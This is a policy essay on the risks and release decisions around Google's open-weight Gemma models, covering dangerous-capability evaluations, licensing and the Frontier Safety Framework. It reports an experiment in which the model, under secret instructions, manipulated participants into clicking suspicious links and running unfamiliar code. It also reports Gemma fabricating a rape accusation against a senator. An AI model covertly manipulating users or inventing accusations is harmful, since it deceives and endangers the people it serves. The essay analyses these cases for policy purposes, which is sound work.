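Gemma 2 27B's test results were reassuring for mid-2024. The model failed even the easiest self-proliferation task, installing a Bitcoin wallet, and did no better than chance on most tests of spotting vulnerable code. Google also gave it multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and rated its knowledge as low, but did not publish the scores.

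The model was better at manipulating people. In one experiment, participants thought they were talking to a chatbot that would help them learn, but it had secret instructions to manipulate them. It persuaded 34% to click a suspicious link and 11% to run unfamiliar code. Riviere and colleagues attribute this partly to participants' trust in the study, and the Gemini models did about as well. Even so, the results suggest that a model far too weak to hack a server could be useful to a scammer.

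The comparison with Gemini 1.0 Ultra is less comfortable for Google. Ultra was its most capable model when Gemma first came out, and Google kept it on its own servers. Four months later, Google released the weights of a model that solved more of the easier hacking challenges and reached more self-proliferation milestones than Ultra.

The tests also do little to support the claim about marginal risk, because Google ran them only on its own models. To show that Gemma 2 added little to what Llama 3 70B could already do, Google needed to run Llama 3 70B on the same challenges. Outsiders could not easily make the comparison themselves, since Google had left out the InterCode challenges that need internet access and warned that its scores were not comparable with other people's. Google also tested only the instruction-tuned models, so the results do not show how capable the models could become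 if an attacker fine-tuned them.

OpenAI later made this sort of comparison before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably to it in tests of practical biological knowledge. This is direct evidence about how much the release would add, at least to biological risk.

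### Gemma 3 and the stronger-model rule

Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025 in four sizes from 1B to 27B, was much more capable. The largest instruction-tuned model scored 89.0 on MATH, up from 55.6 for Gemma 2 27B, and all but the smallest could also interpret images. Google nevertheless tested it less. It ran a "streamlined set of evaluations" that checked how often the models broke its safety policies. It also tested their CBRN knowledge, because they had improved at science, and again rated it as low without giving scores. It published no new results on hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion.

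Google's reason was a heuristic: "thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". It added that it was balancing safety testing with "development speed". The heuristic is sensible because if a strong model cannot do something dangerous, a model that is weaker in every relevant way can't either, so testing both wastes effort. Google had stronger models to rely on, since Gemini 2.0 Pro beat Gemma 3 27B on all ten general benchmarks in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*.

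But the inference only works if the stronger model passed. If that model turned out to be dangerous, its results don't show how much of the danger the weaker model shares. Google did not name the stronger model or give its results.

General ability is also an imperfect guide to particular skills. In Riviere and colleagues' results, Gemma 2 27B did slightly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on two of the five tests of spotting vulnerable code, although Gemini was much better at hacking. The differences were only three and five percentage points, so they are a reason for caution about the claim that stronger models were already available, but they don't refute it.

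Gemini runs behind filters and monitoring, so Google can tolerate abilities in it that would be riskier in a model anyone can alter. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower capability thresholds for open models, and new tests whenever the training methods, architecture or form of release changes. Under those recommendations, Google could not substitute a test of Gemini for a test of Gemma without further work.

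Tse and colleagues would allow lighter checks for models far behind the frontier, but Gemma 3 was not clearly one of them. In Google's own table of preliminary Arena results from 8 March 2025, Gemma 3 27B scored 1338 and shared ninth place among all models, open or closed. Google cited "the number of larger powerful open models", but only one open model in the table ranked above Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1, with 1363. Llama 3.1 405B, which is fifteen times larger than Gemma 3 27B, scored only 1269. The Arena may understate R1's advantage on hard scientific problems, because R1 is trained to reason at length before it answers.

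### If every developer points to the others

Google cited other companies' open models to justify releasing Gemma, and those companies could in turn cite Gemma to justify their own releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes Microsoft on the same grounds. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what existing open models can do, so its risk assessment depends on how much risk other companies are willing to take.

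The claim that stronger models were already available is a good defense of a single release. If Google had withheld Gemma 2, Llama 3 70B would still have been on thousands of computers, and attackers would have lost very little. The claim is a weaker defense of a general policy, because a strong release from Google makes it easier for the next company to justify its own. A company also can't make the claim when its own model is the strongest available, and in June 2024 Google had the strongest open model or one very close to it.

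Small additions can also accumulate. If each new model raised the existing risk of some harm by 5%, every developer could call its own contribution negligible, yet fifteen releases would roughly double the risk. Gemma's abilities grew in a similar way, though its dangers may not have. Gemma 3 27B led Gemma 2 27B by 118 Arena points, enough to win about two-thirds of comparisons, and Google expected both models to have a negligible effect.

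The baseline also rises quickly. In August 2026, Semafor reported that the UK government's AI institute had found the best open models to be only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the existence of stronger models were enough to justify a release, Google could justify releasing more capable models every few months. The *International AI Safety Report* allows that better defences could offset some of the added risk, but Google would have to show that they had. A fixed limit on capabilities would address the problem more directly, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does set capability thresholds.

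### Small models in more hands

Google compared Gemma with larger models that many people cannot run. With its weights compressed to four bits each, Gemma 3 27B takes up 14.1 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop or a single graphics card. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and would need about 336 gigabytes at the same precision. An attacker could rent a server for it, but Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that host models know which ones their customers are using and could help monitor that use. When someone runs Gemma on their own laptop, there is no hosting company to monitor it.

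Google regarded small size as a major benefit. Riviere and colleagues hoped that Gemma 2 would "unlock access to capabilities previously only seen in large-scale LLMs". Wider access that helps students with cheap computers also helps fraudsters with them, so if Google counts it as a benefit, it must also count it as a risk.

A fairer baseline would be the best open model that runs on the same machine. For Gemma 7B that was probably Mistral 7B, which scored nearly as high on MMLU but only about half as high on MATH. The added risk was probably still small, because skill in school and competition mathematics is not much use in most crimes. The worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, would also require far more ability than either model had, and people capable of attempting them could probably afford a server. A model's small size matters more for scams, harassment and propaganda,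 where an attacker wants a lot of passable text, cheaply and in private. Fake sexual images are a precedent, since many of the open image generators that produce them can run on a phone or laptop.

### No reports of malicious use

Google stated in both the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports that it had not yet received any reports of malicious use. It promised to investigate any it received and to do some monitoring of its own, and the Gemma 2 report gives an email address for reporting malicious use.

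The lack of reports of serious misuse is weak evidence that none occurred. Google cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, and the victim of a phishing email cannot tell which model wrote it. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 50% chance that somebody had seriously misused Gemma, and that Google would have heard about it only 5% of the time. After hearing nothing, Google should lower its estimate only to about 49%. A disaster large enough to attract a criminal investigation would be much more likely to be reported, so the lack of reports is better evidence that nothing of that kind had happened.

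Good uses are much easier to find out about than misuse, because people advertise them. Riviere and colleagues could point to Navarasa 2.0, an outside team's adaptation of Gemma to 15 Indian languages. They also cited a study of criminal services built on language models, so they knew that a market for misuse existed. Anyone who built such a service on Gemma would have had good reason to hide it from Google.

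## Gemma 4 and the revised rules, 2025 to 2026

Google rewrote its AI Principles on 4 February 2025, about a month before it released Gemma 3. The 2018 version listed applications Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights. The new version has no such list. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises.

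That post, *Responsible AI*, was by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that there was a global competition to lead in it, and they wanted democracies to lead.

The revised rules keep the test of benefits against risks almost unchanged. Google now commits to developing and deploying AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows the same wording on 24 September 2026. Oddly for a limit, the test appears under "Bold innovation" rather than "Responsible development and deployment".

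Google also dropped its four factors for judging likely misuse. One of them, whether a technology was unique or generally available, had supported its main argument about Gemma better than anything else in the principles. Another, how easily people could adapt a technology to harmful uses, had counted against open weights. Hassabis and Manyika partly kept the uniqueness factor, writing that Google would consider whether its "engagements" relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". That wording seems to refer more to work for customers than to releasing models.

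Google's stated standard for releasing Gemma has meanwhile moved closer to the principles. In February 2024 it claimed only that the benefits outweighed the risks. With Gemma 3 it promised to share models only when it was confident that the benefits "significantly" outweighed the foreseeable risks, and it repeated this for Gemma 4. This standard is about as strict as the principles require, but Google did not publish how it weighed the benefits and risks for either release.

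### The AI Studio withdrawal

In autumn 2025 Google received a public complaint about Gemma that concerned false answers rather than malicious use. At a Senate hearing, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, questioned a Google representative about child abuse allegations that Gemma had made up. She then learned that Gemma, when asked whether she had been accused of rape, had invented an accusation and links to nonexistent news articles. On 31 October she wrote to Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google shut Gemma down until the company could control it.

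Within hours, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for testing and building with models. Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* that Google did not want "non-developers" using Gemma there. Developers could still use it through the API and download the weights.

In a second letter, Blackburn objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, which removing Gemma from AI Studio did not affect (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She was right, and Google had conceded this in 2024 when it called the release irreversible.

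Google never tried to recall the weights, so the episode did not fully test whether their release was irreversible. Google could have closed the API and taken down its official downloads, but it did neither. Doing so would have slowed Gemma's spread without affecting copies people already had. Users also no longer had a duty to switch to a corrected version.

The withdrawal fits Google's earlier argument to the US government that whoever is closest to the final use should usually be responsible for it. Google was closest to that use on AI Studio, while developers were closest elsewhere.

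Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She concluded that Google had deliberately released Gemma without safeguards it knew how to build. She may be partly right, but Gemini could also have done better because it is larger and contains more factual knowledge, or because Google runs it with filters that it cannot attach to downloaded weights. Whitwam was more sympathetic to Google. He noted that clever prompting can get almost any model to produce falsehoods and that no chatbot would meet Blackburn's standard.

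### Gemma 4 and the Apache licence

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 in four sizes and later added a fifth. It was the first Gemma generation under Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that Mistral had used for Mixtral. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, so people can use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose, as long as they pass on the licence, keep the required notices and mark the files they have changed.

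The licence is also irrevocable. Under the old terms, Google had the right to make users who broke the rules delete their copies. It has no such right with Gemma 4, so the release is irreversible in law as well as in practice.

In February 2024, Google wrote on its Open Source Blog that a lack of restrictions could increase the risks from malicious actors. Two years later, in *Gemma 4* (2026) on the same blog, it presented the lack of restrictions as a benefit, promising that developers could modify the models "however they see fit" and build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". It did not explain why the earlier risk was now acceptable.

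Competition is a likely reason. According to VentureBeat, the custom licence had pushed many companies towards Mistral or Alibaba's Qwen models, because lawyers had to interpret its restrictions and Google could change the terms at will.

The change probably makes little difference to criminals, who were unlikely to obey the old terms. It matters more for companies that host models or sell altered versions. The old terms required them to pass Google's restrictions on to their customers. Now a company can offer Gemma 4 with its refusals removed without breaching Google's licence. Safety researchers also benefit, because the old ban on circumventing safety filters had no exception for them.

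Some rules still apply to people who use Gemma 4 on Google's servers. In the thread *GEMMA API. Important question* on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what was allowed when using Gemma through an AI Studio key. The reply was that Google's API terms and Prohibited Use Policy apply to this access, but not to downloading the weights and hosting them yourself. Google DeepMind offers only guidance to people who host the model themselves. In its model card, it encourages developers to add suitable safeguards and refers them to its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit.

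The old terms still appear in some places and can cause confusion. NVIDIA, which hosts a variant called DiffusionGemma, lists Apache 2.0 alongside the Gemma Terms of Use and the Gemma Prohibited Use Policy.

### A stronger model with fewer published safety results

Gemma 4 is far more capable than Gemma 3. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which Google published in July, includes the scores below. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and Terminal Bench Hard tests whether a model can do difficult computer tasks by typing commands.

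| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 89.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.1 | 44.0 | 80.0 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 4.0 | 3.0 | 36.0 |

Part of the gain comes from a "thinking mode", in which Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Even so, E2B, which can run on a phone, roughly matches the largest Gemma 3 model. The 31B model has a rating of 2150 on the programming site Codeforces, where people with that rating hold the title of master.

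In 2024, Gemma's modest abilities were a good reason to think it would be little help to a skilled attacker. That reason is much weaker for Gemma 4, which programs well and which Google DeepMind advertises as able to power "highly capable autonomous agents".

Google nevertheless published less about severe risks than it had for Gemma 2 or Gemma 3. The safety section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* covers child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google reports "major improvements" in every category and "minimal policy violations", but gives no figures. Neither the report nor the model card includes results for hacking, self-replication, persuasion or CBRN knowledge. Google had at least stated that Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge was low.

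Google may have run such tests without publishing them. It says that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models" and that it upheld its Frontier Safety Framework. But treating the two equally is a lower standard than the one Google described in 2024. Google ran its tests without safety filters, which is closer to how people use downloaded models, but it reports no tests of copies fine-tuned to be harmful.

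Google also no longer makes three statements from the Gemma 3 release: that the release would have a negligible effect on overall risk, that releasing weights is irreversible, and that Google had received no reports of malicious use. It gives no reason for the omissions. It still writes that it must weigh openness against malicious use, and that it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage".

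Google's emphasis has shifted towards business customers. It opens the safety section by saying that open models are becoming central to "enterprise infrastructure", so "provenance and security are paramount". On its product page, *Gemma 4*, Google DeepMind promises the same infrastructure security protocols as for its proprietary models. These assurances are useful to a bank that wants to know its copy is genuine, but they do little to protect people from a Gemma user who tries to defraud them.

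### Whether the old claim would still hold

Oddly, Google dropped the claim about stronger open models just as the evidence for it improved. These are the leading open models in its Arena table of 19 June 2026, with both Gemma generations for comparison:

| Open model | Arena score | Total weights |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 1475 | 744 billion |
| GLM 5.2 (Max) | 1471 | 744 billion |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1466 | 1 trillion |
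| Kimi K2.6 | 1460 | 1 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Thinking | 1458 | 1.6 trillion |
| GLM 5 | 1457 | 744 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1456 | 1.6 trillion |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1451 | 31 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1366 | 27 billion |

Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd among all models, open and closed, whereas Gemma 3 27B had shared ninth place around its launch. GLM 5.1's 24-point lead is larger than the margins of error, but it corresponds to winning only about 53% of comparisons.

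The table dates from eleven weeks after the launch, so it makes the claim look a little stronger than it was at the time. In the chart Google DeepMind published for launch day, only GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were ahead of Gemma 4 31B, by about five points or fewer. That is practically a tie, but it still shows that people could already download models of similar ability.

These rivals are more than twenty times larger than Gemma. With four-bit weights, GLM 5.1 would need about 372 gigabytes, while Gemma 4 31B needs 19.2 gigabytes and fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Qwen3.5 27B, an open model of about the same size as Gemma, is a better comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B 39 points on the Intelligence Index and Qwen3.5 27B 42. Gemma was 47 points ahead of Qwen on the Arena, but the Arena measures popularity more than ability.

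So Google could fairly have claimed in April 2026 that people could already get a similar model for the same hardware. That claim would have partly conflicted with its marketing in the launch post, *Gemma 4*, which calls the models "byte for byte, the most capable" open ones. Even if Google had made that claim, general scores could not have shown that the added risk was negligible.

### How a Gemma model would pass the Frontier Safety Framework

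Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, three months after releasing the first Gemma. Version 3.1 (Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) is dated 17 April 2026, two weeks after Gemma 4 came out, so version 3.0 was in force at the time of the release.

The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Other levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. For some risks, version 3.1 adds lower Tracked Capability Levels to cover harm that would be significant but not severe.

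To assess misuse risk, Google measures how much a model helps compared with a baseline without generative AI. This is an important strength because the threshold doesn't change when other companies release better models.

However, a new Gemma model might not face the full assessment. The framework covers "frontier" models, which Google defines as those whose general capabilities are near or above those of its other models. As long as Gemini stays well ahead, Gemma could become very capable without counting as frontier. For models outside the frontier, Google "may" check size, benchmark scores and similar evidence to see whether a full assessment is necessary, but it does not promise to do this check.

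If Google carries out the full assessment, it tests the model for the specific threats, giving it extra tools and computing power to bring out its abilities. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk, and Google can release it. Gemma 4 would probably pass this way, but Google has not published the results that would confirm it.

A model that reaches a critical level for misuse must meet two conditions:

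1. **Remaining risk.** Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument for that conclusion, which an internal governance body reviews.
2. **Security of the weights.** Google must protect the weights to a recommended standard or judge that its existing protection is adequate. Alternatively, it can judge that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

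The exception for open release applies only to security, where it makes sense because protecting weights from theft serves no purpose if Google publishes them. Google must still show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

That would be very hard to show for an open model. Google's suggested safeguards include monitoring, closing accounts, fixing jailbreaks and verifying users, none of which it can do on other people's computers. Google could still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but it acknowledges in its framework that releasing weights may let people remove such safeguards. It also treats a large public deployment as riskier than a small private one.

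The decision therefore probably depends on other companies' models. If similarly capable models are publicly available with few safeguards, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. This is a more careful version of its 2024 argument, because Google now compares safeguards as well as abilities. A well-protected model behind an API would not justify releasing an unprotected Gemma, and in Google's example the other model must come from another company. But the result still depends on how much risk other companies take, because the fixed threshold only triggers a review, and the review can then use a baseline that shifts as other companies release models.

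Google does not apply this reasoning to every danger. Its factors for judging the remaining risk from models that could greatly speed up AI research do not include what other public models can do. For CBRN, it warns that a leak of weights at the critical level "could be highly damaging" because defences are difficult to build. A deliberate release would give even more people the same weights, so it is hard to see how Google could justify one.

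The open-release exception is also worded more loosely than the AI Principles, requiring benefits to "outweigh" risks but not to outweigh them substantially. Google describes the framework as consistent with its principles, so the stricter test presumably still applies, but it would be better to write it into the exception.

### A billion downloads

Google counted 400 million Gemma downloads by the launch of Gemma 4 and over a billion by 20 August 2026, an average of more than four million a day between those dates. TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* notes that Google did not explain how it counted downloads or break the total down by model. The total excludes copies built into Android and Chrome. It also isn't a count of users, since one developer or automated system can download a model many times.

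Some of these downloads are of models without any safety tuning. The pretrained version of Gemma 4 31B was downloaded about 800,000 times from Hugging Face in one month.

The benefits are easier to see than in 2024, when Google could name only broad fields such as science and education. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) report in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that NASA and two startups run Gemma in orbit to analyse images, which saves scarce bandwidth. India's National Health Authority uses Gemma 4 to turn medical reports into standard digital records in an app with over 100 million downloads. Researchers from Yale and Google built C2S-Scale, a model of single cells, on Gemma and used it to find a new pathway for cancer therapy, which they confirmed in living cells.

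The satellites are an especially good argument for open weights, because a model on a distant server is of little use when the connection is the limiting factor. C2S-Scale is a weaker argument for a public release, because Google's own researchers helped build it and could have used the weights anyway.

Farabet, a vice president at Google DeepMind, and Lacombe, a product director there, do not discuss misuse in their post. They also do not say how capable a future Gemma would have to be for Google to keep its weights private.
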